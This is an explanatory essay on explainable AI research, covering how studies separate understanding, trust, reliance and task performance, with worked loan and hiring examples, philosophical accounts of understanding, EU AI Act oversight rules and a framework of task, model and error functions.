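# Human understanding of AI behaviour, and how studies separate it from trust, reliance and task performance

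## What do understanding, trust, reliance and task performance each mean?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. Researchers were pursuing this aim before the field had its name. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, so researchers have to produce explanations by other means. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) counts any information that helps people understand the model as an explanation. Global explanations describe the model's overall logic, for instance by ranking the features that matter most across all loan applications. Local explanations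 describe a single output, for instance by telling a rejected applicant what she would have to change to get the loan.

People want several things from an explanation, which makes it hard to say when it has worked. A bank that explains a lending model to its staff may hope that they will understand the model, trust it, follow its recommendations and make better loans. A person can show one of these outcomes without the others.

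### The definitions

Understanding is a person's grasp of how an AI system behaves and why. It varies in form and degree, and nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists approach it through the mental model, a person's internal picture of how a system works. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that can reveal this model, such as stating what the system would output for a given profile, naming the kinds of information it uses, or imagining the situations in which it would fail. Success on such tasks is demonstrated understanding.

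Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system, and a questionnaire is enough to measure it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents one for "explanation satisfaction", which it defines as the degree to which users feel that they understand. Users rate whether an explanation is satisfying, sufficiently detailed and seemingly complete, so someone could agree with every item and still misunderstand the system.

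Prediction is one test of demonstrated understanding. The person looks at an input and says what the model will output. (Machine-learning papers also call the model's own output a prediction, but here the word means the person's forecast.) A correct forecast may come from a good grasp of the model or from a lucky rule of thumb, so Hoffman and colleagues advise researchers to also collect a confidence rating and a written justification.

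Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by asking the person. The shortest scale that Hoffman and colleagues describe has two questions, one on whether the person trusts the machine's outputs and one on whether they would follow its advice. Even the second question measures only intent, and the person may act differently when the advice arrives.

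Reliance is a behaviour that an observer can record case by case, as a person accepts or rejects a system's advice. Many studies, however, record how often people agree with a model and call the result trust. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) classes agreement rates as "observed trust", alongside the "self-reported" trust measured by questionnaires. Another survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), argues that trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour are separate constructs, since workload, time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether someone takes advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds that a person may have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it.

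Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

Task performance is how often the person working with the AI reaches the correct decision, so it measures the two together. Hoffman and colleagues warn that one cannot neatly separate the system's performance from its user's. They also use the word "performance" loosely, listing the correctness of a user's predictions about the AI both as a test of the user's mental model and as a kind of "performance".

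The measures differ in what, if anything, researchers compare the person's answer with. In a prediction test of understanding, they compare it with the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For task performance, they compare it with the truth. For reliance, they compare the person's final decision with the advice. A trust questionnaire records only the person's own report, with no outside standard to check it against.

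### Three loan officers

Suppose a bank tries out a lending model on 100 applications whose right answers it already knows. The model recommends approval or rejection for each and is right in 80 cases. Three loan officers, Ana, Ben and Cora, each decide all 100. In a separate test, they see applications without the recommendation and predict what the model will recommend. With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%.

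Ana follows the model every time. Ben overrides it in 12 cases, and the model is wrong in 9 of them. Cora distrusts the model and works alone.

| | Ana | Ben | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs predicted correctly | about 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Trust in the model | not known | not known | low |
| Recommendations followed, of 100 | 100 | 88 | none |
| Right recommendations followed, of 80 | 80 | 77 | none |
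| Wrong recommendations rejected, of 20 | 0 | 9 | works without advice |
| Correct final decisions, of 100 | 80 | 86 | 70 |

Ben's total is the model's 80 correct answers, plus the 9 errors he corrected, minus the 3 correct recommendations he rejected. He left 11 errors uncorrected.

Ana's and Ben's scores differ by 40 percentage points on the prediction test, but the accuracy of their final decisions differs by only 6. A researcher who measured reliance and treated a high count as success would rank Ana first, although she relies on a system whose behaviour she cannot anticipate. Ben differs from her in rejecting 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations, along with 3 right ones, and only a measure of appropriate reliance shows this difference.

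Ben and Cora score the same on the prediction test. They differ in reliance and may differ in trust, and their task performance differs by 16 points.

Cora is far better than Ana at predicting the model, but Ana scores 10 points higher on correct decisions. An explanation that made officers like Cora perform like Ana would look like a success in a study that scored only final decisions, even though those officers would have lost what they knew about the model. The opposite change would look like a success in a study that scored only prediction, but it would make the bank's lending worse.

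The table lists Ana's trust as unknown because she may follow the model for other reasons, such as the bank's instructions or a lack of time. Cora follows no advice, but her decisions will often match the model's. She is right in 70 cases and the model in 80, and each case has only two possible answers, so they must agree in at least 50 cases and could agree in as many as 90. A study that measured reliance by the agreement rate could therefore record substantial reliance in someone who never looked at the advice. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that agreement alone does not show how advice influenced a person.

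We also can't conclude from the numbers that Ben catches errors because he can predict the model, since Cora predicts it equally well. Ben may just know more about lending.

### Where the distinction came from

Researchers studying industrial automation were separating trust from performance in the 1990s. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites work from that decade in which a machine's errors lowered people's trust without affecting overall performance. Machine learning researchers began drawing these distinctions later, in two papers about the word "interpretability".

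Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that the word covered several ideas. His treatment of trust is the clearest case. If trust is confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability is unnecessary. If trust is a feeling of ease, a person might feel it towards a well-understood model even when the understanding served no purpose. Trust might also mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control does no harm if the model errs only where people err too, but if it errs on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a supervisor. This is why the bank needs Ben, since a loan officer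 can spot at least 9 of the model's 20 errors.

Lipton also gave an early and strict definition of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the output. A linear model with thousands of features fails this standard, just as a neural network does. Later experimenters use the word more loosely, to mean how well people can predict a model's outputs by any means. Lipton warned that explanations produced after the fact can be plausible without being faithful to what drives a model's behaviour. This could happen, for example, in a project he discusses that used human players' explanations to train a second model to describe a game-playing agent's strategy in words. The warning bears on every satisfaction questionnaire, because a developer who tunes explanations to please people may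 mislead them, deliberately or not.

A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as a system's ability to explain or present itself to people in understandable terms, and considered how to evaluate it. They described two common practices in the field. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable. This infers understanding from task performance, and Ana would pass by this standard. Others declared a class of models, such as short rule lists, interpretable and then optimised within that class, without involving people in the evaluation.

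In their place they proposed three kinds of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. It measures whether the explanation improves the result that the system exists to deliver. It is expensive, and the authors want it to include a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by humans help other people with the same task.
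- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives people, often without expertise, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation they receive an explanation and an input and must produce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation they see an input and an output and must say what change would alter the output or, in a variant, what a given change would do to it.
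- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses a formal proxy such as sparsity, meaning how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

These categories sort studies by realism and cost rather than by the outcomes defined above. Forward simulation and choosing the better of two explanations are both human-grounded, but the first tests understanding and the second records a preference. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "human-grounded" alone what a study measured.

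The call for evidence had modest effects. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a decade of literature that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned evaluation with people in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. A keyword search will miss some studies, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Such questions measure perceived understanding or preference but don't test demonstrated understanding.

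### The assumed chain

People who treat these outcomes as interchangeable do so mostly because there is a plausible account of how each leads to the next. In the standard version, as Hoffman and colleagues give it, instruction in how to use a system gives the user a first mental model. Experience with the system, including its explanations, refines that model. A good mental model then leads to appropriate trust and reliance and to good performance. Hoffman and colleagues introduce this account with the words "by hypothesis" and attach a separate set of measures to each stage so that others can test it.

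Hoffman and colleagues add that, if the chain holds, a measure of performance also measures the quality of the user's mental model. Researchers could then count correct decisions instead of conducting laborious interviews. But they say that this "is not to be taken for granted", and cite an older experiment in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect. Those operators were in Ana's position. Hoffman and colleagues therefore propose examining the mental models of 10 to 12 participants first, and using performance as a measure of understanding only if the two agree.

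Langer and colleagues propose that a method of explanation provides information, the information improves someone's understanding, and the understanding affects whether that person's wishes for the system are met. Trust and performance are two such wishes among many. An applicant wants fairness, a regulator wants to know who is accountable, and a developer wants to find bugs. Explanations are supposed to help meet all these wishes by improving understanding, so understanding has a different role from the benefits it leads to. Circumstances can weaken the steps before and after understanding. A hurried user may learn little from a good explanation, and a high-stakes decision may require more understanding than a trivial one.

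The two versions treat trust differently. Hoffman and colleagues aim for *appropriate* trust, which can mean less trust. Langer and colleagues separate being able to judge whether a system deserves trust from actually trusting it. They point out that understanding can improve a person's judgement while reducing their trust, because someone who learns where a system fails has reason to doubt it. Cora's distrust might therefore mean the explanation worked. It would still hurt her results, since she does worse alone than the model does, and the bank would need to find out whether she had learned that the model fails in certain cases or had just come to dislike it.

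As of 2021, little evidence supported the chain. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that named benefits of explainable AI, and most did not test them. More than 60 sources asserted, without empirical investigation, that explainable AI helps people calibrate their trust. Two reported evidence for this benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

To test whether explanations improve decisions by improving understanding, a study has to measure understanding as well as decisions. Suppose that loan officers who receive explanations make better decisions than those who do not. The explanations may have taught them how the model behaves, or may have made its recommendations more persuasive. If the model is right 80% of the time, an officer who is right 70% of the time on her own would improve to 80% by following it blindly, with no gain in understanding. Testing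 whether the officers can predict the model's recommendations could distinguish these two explanations, which their decisions alone cannot do.

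## What does it take to understand an AI system's behaviour?

Ben and Cora, the loan officers who could predict the bank's model, understood something about it that Ana did not, but they may not have been able to repair it or explain a rejection to an applicant. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose describing understanding in terms of such abilities, so that "she understands the system" describes what she can do with it. They want a description that philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists can share, and that researchers can test in experiments.

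### Six groups of abilities

Their running example is a company that uses an AI system to rank job applicants, one of whom is called April. The system bases the ranking on résumés and cognitive test results, and a hiring manager uses it to decide whom to interview.

Recognizing means knowing what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognizes that the number 10 beside April's name is her place in the ranking. Recognizing this is enough to follow the system's recommendations, and Ana may have understood no more than that. Some outputs are hard to recognize. For example, a layperson may not know that the highlights in a saliency map mark the parts of an image that influenced the system's output.

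Assessing means judging whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate. General knowledge is sometimes enough, as when an image classifier labels a person as a gorilla. The fairness of April's rank is harder to judge, because it may depend on which parts of her application the system used. A manager can see that a ranking is absurd even if they couldn't have predicted it.

Predicting means anticipating, at least roughly, what the system will output for a given input. An experienced careers consultant expects the system to rank April highly and so encourages her to apply.

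Intervening means acting on the system to reach a goal. If April knows that certain information is influential, she might add it to her application. A developer might make the system fairer by changing how it processes applications, which takes much more technical knowledge.

Explaining a system's behaviour means giving the causes of an output or describing how the system's parts work together. Suppose the hiring system is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a branching series of questions. Pointing to April's level of education partly explains her rank. A complete explanation would cover the questions, their arrangement and how they combine to produce the ranking.

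Designing means specifying which components a system needs and how they must fit together to meet given requirements. Speith and colleagues do not count training a neural network as designing, because the developer who trains it doesn't specify how it works.

They arrange the groups in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share the level just below designing. Abilities higher in the pyramid tend to be more demanding, but there are exceptions. An engineer who knows nothing about the job might be able to explain exactly how the system ranked April but not say whether the rank was appropriate.

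Researchers had tested most of these abilities before anyone grouped them this way. In the experiments that Speith and colleagues cite, participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that worked in different ways (assessing), worked out a decision tree's output for a given input (predicting), and found which values to change to alter a classification (intervening). Speith and colleagues know of no experiment on designing.

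### Why people can learn to predict by watching

Suppose the consultant has noticed that members of an engineering society nearly always rank near the top. The system ignores membership and uses the applicant's degree, but almost every member has an engineering degree, so the consultant's forecasts are still right. April, who has a different degree, joins the society to improve her rank, but her rank doesn't change. Watching inputs and outputs did not show the consultant whether membership or the degree mattered, and he could predict well without knowing.

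Speith and colleagues compare predicting with "association", the lowest rung of the "ladder of causation" that Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie described in 2018. People on that rung know which things go together. People on the second rung know what happens when they change something, and people on the top rung know what would have happened if things had been different.

Intervening also reverses the direction of reasoning. The consultant predicts by working out the rank from an application. April works back from the rank she wants to the changes that would produce it, so she has to know which variables the system responds to.

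Observation is occasionally enough to tell two influences apart. The consultant could have done so if he had seen many society members without the degree and many engineers outside the society, but real applicants rarely vary in this way. It is quicker to submit the same application twice, once with the society membership and once without it. The developer's kind of intervention requires still more information, because even a perfect record of inputs and outputs doesn't show which internal component to alter.

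In an experiment, the consultant would do well at forward simulation on ordinary applications but would fail a counterfactual simulation that changed only the society membership.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl et al., 2023) divides understanding into two forms. Comprehension is "knowing that", which a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep.

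Understanding a program can involve comprehension, which is knowing how it works, and enabledness, which is being able to do something with it. Each can be shallow or deep. For example, a short program might print a counting song about 99 bottles, subtracting one bottle each time round. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and repeats its instructions as long as the counter is above zero. With deep comprehension, she also notices that it will eventually print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her make the song start at 77, but she needs deep enabledness to rewrite the program so that it prints "1 bottle" instead.

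A person can have one form of understanding without the other. Native speakers of English use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly, but many could not state the rule. Someone who has read a great deal about hand spinning may know a lot about wheels and fibres but be unable to spin a usable thread. Buschmeier and colleagues think it is rare to have a lot of one form and very little of the other, because each tends to deepen the other. A person who can't program might run a script and, with help, adapt it a little, but she won't get much further without learning what the commands mean.

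Buschmeier and colleagues also apply the scheme to a bank's website, where an automated system refuses a client a loan. The client asks what would have to be different and tries other incomes, loan amounts and terms. She learns that the variables interact, so small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one. The scheme classes this as comprehension. She also gets better at predicting the decision for changed inputs, which Buschmeier and colleagues count as enabledness.

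This distinction helps to explain why intervening and explaining share a level of the pyramid. Explaining requires a person to put what she knows into words, and intervening requires the technical skill to change something. She may be able to do either one without the other. Experiments can therefore miss comprehension if they test only predictions, or miss what people are able to do if they test only explanations.

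### One output or the whole system

Why the system ranked April in tenth place is a narrower question than how it ranks people. Philosophers call the narrower kind of understanding "understanding-why". They use "objectual understanding" for grasping a whole system and how its parts depend on one another. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that understanding-why is a local version of objectual understanding.

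Páez's argument starts from a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. The man knows why the earth is warming, but Páez holds that he doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa. To answer such questions, he would need some grasp of the atmosphere in general.

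Suppose the company tells April that a two-year gap in employment lowered her rank. She can repeat this, but she may not know whether a one-year gap would have mattered, or whether another qualification would have made up for it. To work that out, she needs to know something about how the system treats applications like hers, but not how it treats everyone else's.

Páez doubts that people can acquire this knowledge by trying out inputs. He argues that a person who changes values and watches the results has a weak basis for generalising, whereas real counterfactual reasoning draws on knowledge of how the model works. By this standard, the client on the bank's website has learned rather little. That seems too strict, since she can check each forecast immediately, and repeated success on varied cases is good evidence that her generalisation holds for similar cases. Páez's doubt is more serious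 for cases unlike any she has tried, for example if she has entered only salaried incomes and then becomes self-employed.

Beisbart (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs and why some models do exceptionally well on new data. Understanding every individual output would still leave open the second question, which is about the model as a whole and concerns both how it works and how it relates to the world. Beisbart also treats AI both as something to understand and as a tool for understanding other things. Biologists can learn about proteins from AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million of them, without learning how it arrives at its predictions.

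### Does an explanation have to be true?

Philosophers of science have traditionally required explanations to be true. If false explanations counted, the Ptolemaic theory, which puts the earth at the centre of the universe, would explain the movements of the planets. Some philosophers make the same demand of understanding why something happened. Páez discusses an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard concludes that the man clearly does not understand why his house burned down.

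Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for opaque models such as neural networks. Their outputs come from functions that may involve millions of interdependent values, and training adds randomness, so he holds that people cannot trace an output to particular causes. He would rather drop the requirement than conclude that nobody can understand these systems.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes a representation as "true enough" when it is inaccurate but serves its purpose. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but an engineer can use it to find out why a bridge collapsed. A subway map distorts distances and the routes of tunnels, but passengers can rely on it because it shows the right lines, stations and intersections.

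The equivalent in AI is a simple stand-in model, such as a short decision tree that approximates a neural network over some range of cases. Páez sets three conditions for a good stand-in. It must fit the original closely enough, its makers must say where it fails, and its intended audience must be able to understand it.

Páez's premise is open to dispute. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable. Randomness in training is also a weaker obstacle than Páez suggests, because a trained network's weights are normally fixed and a computer can record every calculation that leads from an application to a rank. That record would be true but far too long for anyone to follow, which is the problem that Lipton's strict definition of simulatability identifies. Páez could therefore base his argument on the more modest claim that people can grasp only simplified accounts.

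A simple account of a system's behaviour can still be true. "The system used her degree" leaves out almost everything but may be entirely correct. A stand-in model is inaccurate as well as incomplete, because it will sometimes give different outputs from the original and may reach the same outputs in a different way.

Whether this matters depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the hiring system on 95 of every 100 applicants, but uses an applicant's age where the system uses years of experience. The consultant can safely use the tree to predict the system's decisions. An auditor who used it to check whether the system considers age would wrongly conclude that it does, just as the homeowner wrongly blamed vandals. The engineer's falsehood is harmless because it barely affects the calculation he needs. So a high rate of agreement shows that a stand-in is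 true enough for prediction, but not whether it is true enough to answer questions about causes.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Someone understands a model's behaviour if they know which outputs go with which inputs, and its mechanism if they know the internal calculations that connect them. Psychologists draw a related distinction for everyday objects. In an example Páez takes from Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, an alarm clock beeps both because its owner set it to wake her and because a circuit connected the buzzer to its power source. The owner can rely on the clock without knowing about the circuit.

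Buschmeier and colleagues cite a study of behaviour by Mindlin and colleagues (2024), which measured how well users of a dialogue-based explanation system could predict income. Such tests require only the model's outputs, not a theory of its internal workings.

Claims about mechanism are harder to check. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain a neural network in enough detail that someone could rebuild it by setting the connections by hand. Success would be strong evidence for their explanation, but most claims about a network's internals aren't tested this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily such claims can go wrong. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the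 fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. Some areas passed by chance because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues report that methods for explaining AI systems can produce artefacts. Researchers have obtained plausible-looking explanations from neural networks with random connections, which had learned nothing. The methods they used include feature attribution, probes (small classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal activity) and sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into features of which only a few are active at a time. Even causal analyses can produce misleading explanations. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives. They also stress identifiability,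 which is whether the evidence could single out one explanation at all. If two mechanisms would produce the same evidence, collecting more evidence of that kind won't help to choose between them.

Behaviour is easier to test, but Páez thinks that people who know only a model's behaviour have given up on explaining why it does what it does. He worries that old patterns may fail when new data differ from past data, and that only knowledge of the mechanism would show which patterns the model depends on. He also argues that nobody can assign guilt for a harmful decision if "the only information available is the previous predictive accuracy" of the model. This second argument is weaker than he suggests, because a record of accuracy gives much less information than knowledge of behaviour. An auditor who knows how the hiring system's outputs change with an applicant's sex may have strong evidence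 of discrimination without looking inside the system. Páez accepts that users of book or film recommendations don't need to know the mechanism, since a bad suggestion does them little harm.

### Are abilities only signs of understanding?

A critic may object that a list of abilities describes the results of understanding but not what understanding is. Speith and colleagues take this objection from Krishnan (2020), who made it about interpretability. Some examples support it. A person may understand a system well but lack the language to explain it or the access to intervene. Someone else may recite an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck.

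Speith and colleagues reply that they want a concept researchers can use, not an account of what understanding ultimately is. They add that people in high-stakes settings often need the ability itself, because an overseer who understands a system but can't act on that understanding is no use as an overseer. They also deny that reciting an explanation or making a lucky guess counts as explaining or predicting. Researchers can detect recitation and luck by asking participants to put an explanation in their own words or to make predictions for a range of changed inputs.

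Using more test cases makes it less likely that a participant succeeds by luck. Someone who guesses between two equally likely outputs has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten right in a row. But more cases don't rule out success through a crude rule of thumb. If the hiring system rejects 90 of every 100 applicants, a participant who always answers "reject" scores 90% without knowing anything about which applicants the system favours. A researcher can choose cases on which that rule fails, but another shortcut may still work on them. Demonstrated understanding is therefore always relative to the cases in the test. Speith and colleagues concede that, on a more demanding philosophical account of understanding, measures of ability are fallible proxies.

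Krishnan also suggests dropping the concept and working directly on aims such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that different aims often require the same abilities, and that even when a system is fair, people still need some way to find that out.

### Different roles need different abilities

In the hiring example, April needs to assess whether a protected characteristic, such as her sex, influenced her rejection. Sam, an external auditor, has to assess the system's results across all applicants and predict whether they will continue to meet the definition of fairness he is applying. If they don't, a developer has to intervene. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions in favour of models that people can understand from the start. Speith and colleagues interpret this as a demand for the ability to design.

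European law makes some of these distinctions for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance lists tools that rank job candidates among its examples of such systems. The Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight, as amended up to 27 July 2026. Companies must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. The table matches each to the closest of the six abilities.

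| What Article 14 says overseers must be enabled to do | Closest ability |
|---|---|
| Properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Assessing and predicting |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | None |
| Correctly interpret its output | Recognizing, sometimes assessing |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Assessing |
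| Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt | Intervening, in a limited sense |

Predicting belongs in the first row because a manager can't notice unexpected performance without some expectation of what the system will do. The last row requires less than what Speith and colleagues mean by intervening, because anyone can press a stop button without knowing which variables affect the ranking.

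Awareness of over-reliance has no counterpart among the six because it concerns the overseer's own habits. A manager could know the model well and still approve its rankings out of fatigue. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, finds that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The paper also examines how hard the duty would be to enforce. Article 14 sets no test for whether an overseer has acquired any of the five abilities.

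None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. It will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

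A separate provision covers people like April, who are not overseers. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision may ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These explanations might help April assess whether the company treated her fairly, but the provision does not entitle her to learn what she would have to change to rank higher next time.

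## What is a person meant to understand: the task, the model or its errors?

A loan officer might want to know who will repay, what the model will recommend, or when its recommendation will be wrong. People call all three "understanding the AI", but only the second question concerns the model alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, assigned each question a mathematical function and used the functions to work out what an explanation can teach.

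### Three functions

The task decision boundary, f, maps each input to its correct answer. For the bank, f takes an application and returns whether the applicant would repay. The model decision boundary, g, maps the same application to the model's output. Model error, z, compares the two:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

A person has beliefs about each function, which Chen and colleagues write as fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. They define understanding as how close the belief is to the function, so someone who correctly predicts every output understands g perfectly. The scheme doesn't cover perceived understanding, because they leave out subjective ratings.

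Which function matters depends on the person's role. A loan officer mainly wants to get the task itself (f) right, while a rejected applicant may care most about whether the model made an error (z), since an error would be grounds for an appeal.

Chen and colleagues count knowing which features matter to a model as part of understanding g, the model's mapping from inputs to outputs. This works for any question that can be answered by changing the inputs and comparing the outputs. For example, the hiring system's g includes its outputs for two applications that differ only in membership of an engineering society, even if the system never receives such a pair. However, the framework covers only behaviour, because systems with different mechanisms can have the same g. It also fits classification better than text generation, where a question may have many acceptable answers. Chen and colleagues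 leave the extension to text generation for future work.

### An example with incomes

Suppose applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone with an income of 40 or more would repay a loan, and nobody else would. The model approves applicants with incomes of 50 or more, so it wrongly rejects those from 40 up to 50, who make up 10% of all applicants.

Dana, a loan officer, believes both cut-offs are 50. She predicts every model output correctly and judges repayment correctly for 90% of applicants, because she is wrong only where the model is. She detects none of the model's errors because she never suspects one.

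Emil also knows the model's cut-off is 50, but he thinks people repay from 30 upwards. He too predicts every output and judges repayment correctly 90% of the time. Unlike Dana, he suspects every rejection between 30 and 50, so he catches all the model's errors and raises an equal number of false alarms.

Fay knows that people with incomes of 40 or more repay, and she assumes that the model uses the same cut-off. She judges repayment perfectly but mispredicts the model's output for 10% of applicants. She expects the model to make no errors, but when she sees it reject someone with an income of 45, she knows at once that it is wrong.

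| Per 100 applicants | Dana | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed cut-off for repayment (true value 40) | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Believed cut-off for the model (true value 50) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Outputs predicted correctly | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Repayment judged correctly | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Errors detected, of 10, before seeing the output | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors detected, of 10, after seeing the output | 0 | 10 | 10 |
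| False alarms | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Dana and Emil get identical scores on tests of f and g. They would also tie if a researcher asked them whether the model is right about each applicant and counted their correct answers. Dana, who always answers yes, would be right 90 times, and so would Emil. To see the difference between them, the researcher has to count detected errors and false alarms separately.

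These three officers find errors by comparing what they believe about repayment with what they believe the model does. Chen and colleagues don't require this comparison. A coworker might warn a new officer that the model is unreliable for incomes in the forties. When she sees its recommendation for such an applicant, she can reverse it, because there are only two possible answers.

### What earlier experiments measured

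Chen and colleagues used the three functions to sort 32 papers reporting experiments that included machine explanations and measured understanding quantitatively. Their table lists 35 papers, including three from 2022 that were probably late additions. They knew of no quantitative behavioural measure that fell outside the scheme.

The most common measure was the accuracy of people's final decisions after they had seen the model's output and an explanation. Chen and colleagues class this as a measure of f, a person's understanding of the task. But Ana would then count as understanding lending because of 80 correct decisions that she copied from the model.

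Researchers measured understanding of the model (g) with forward and counterfactual simulation, or by asking people to pick out the most influential feature. They measured understanding of the model's errors (z) by scoring appropriate reliance. In a yes-or-no task where people see the model's output, this is the same as scoring their final decisions, because anyone who accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice has answered correctly. Many experiments therefore count as tests of understanding of both the task (f) and the model's errors.

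For instance, Colin and colleagues (2022) measured only participants' understanding of the model (g), while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) measured their understanding of the task, the model and its errors. Two experiments with the same type of explanation could therefore get opposite results without contradicting each other, if one asked participants to predict the model's output and the other asked them to decide the case themselves.

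### What changes when people see the output

Chen and colleagues draw the influences on a person's beliefs as arrows in a causal diagram. They introduce an operator called *show* to represent a person receiving a piece of information. Showing the model's output makes the person's belief about that output correct and removes every other influence on that belief. When the bank shows Fay a rejection, for example, her assumption about the model's cut-off no longer affects what she thinks the model recommended. The standard *do* operator of causal analysis represents forcing a variable to take some value, whereas showing a recommendation leaves it unchanged and affects only how the officer forms her beliefs.

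What Fay can work out about f and z depends on what she knows about the task. In an emulation task, such as sorting articles by topic or recognising objects in photographs, people already know the right answers and developers train the model to reproduce them. In a discovery task, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or spotting fake hotel reviews, people do not know the answers. Chen and colleagues treat emulation and discovery as two ends of a spectrum. Fay's task is at the emulation end because she knows exactly who will repay, but real lending is close to the discovery end.

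In an emulation task, the person knows the right answer, so once they see the model's output, they can also tell whether the model made an error in that case.

In a discovery task, it is much less clear how a person's beliefs affect one another. When Ben overrode the bank's model, he may have first decided that the applicant would repay and then inferred that the model was wrong. Or he may have noticed something suspicious about the recommendation and then changed his mind about the applicant. People can also learn about the task from the recommendations. So if accuracy improves, researchers can't conclude without further assumptions that people have become better at spotting errors.

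### The two theorems

Theorem 1 covers cases in which the person does not see the output. Chen and colleagues show that an explanation derived from g alone can then improve the person's understanding of g. Without the explanation, she has the input but no information about what the model does with it. If the bank tells Fay that an applicant with an income of 45 is 5 short of the model's cut-off, she can work out that the cut-off is 50.

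The theorem shows that someone who makes full use of the information can improve, but it does not guarantee that a given explanation will teach anything general. Some explanations just reveal the model's output, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) noted about their own charts in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Orange bars showed features that pointed to a high income and blue bars showed features that pointed to a low one, so anyone could work out the output by comparing the total lengths of the two colours.

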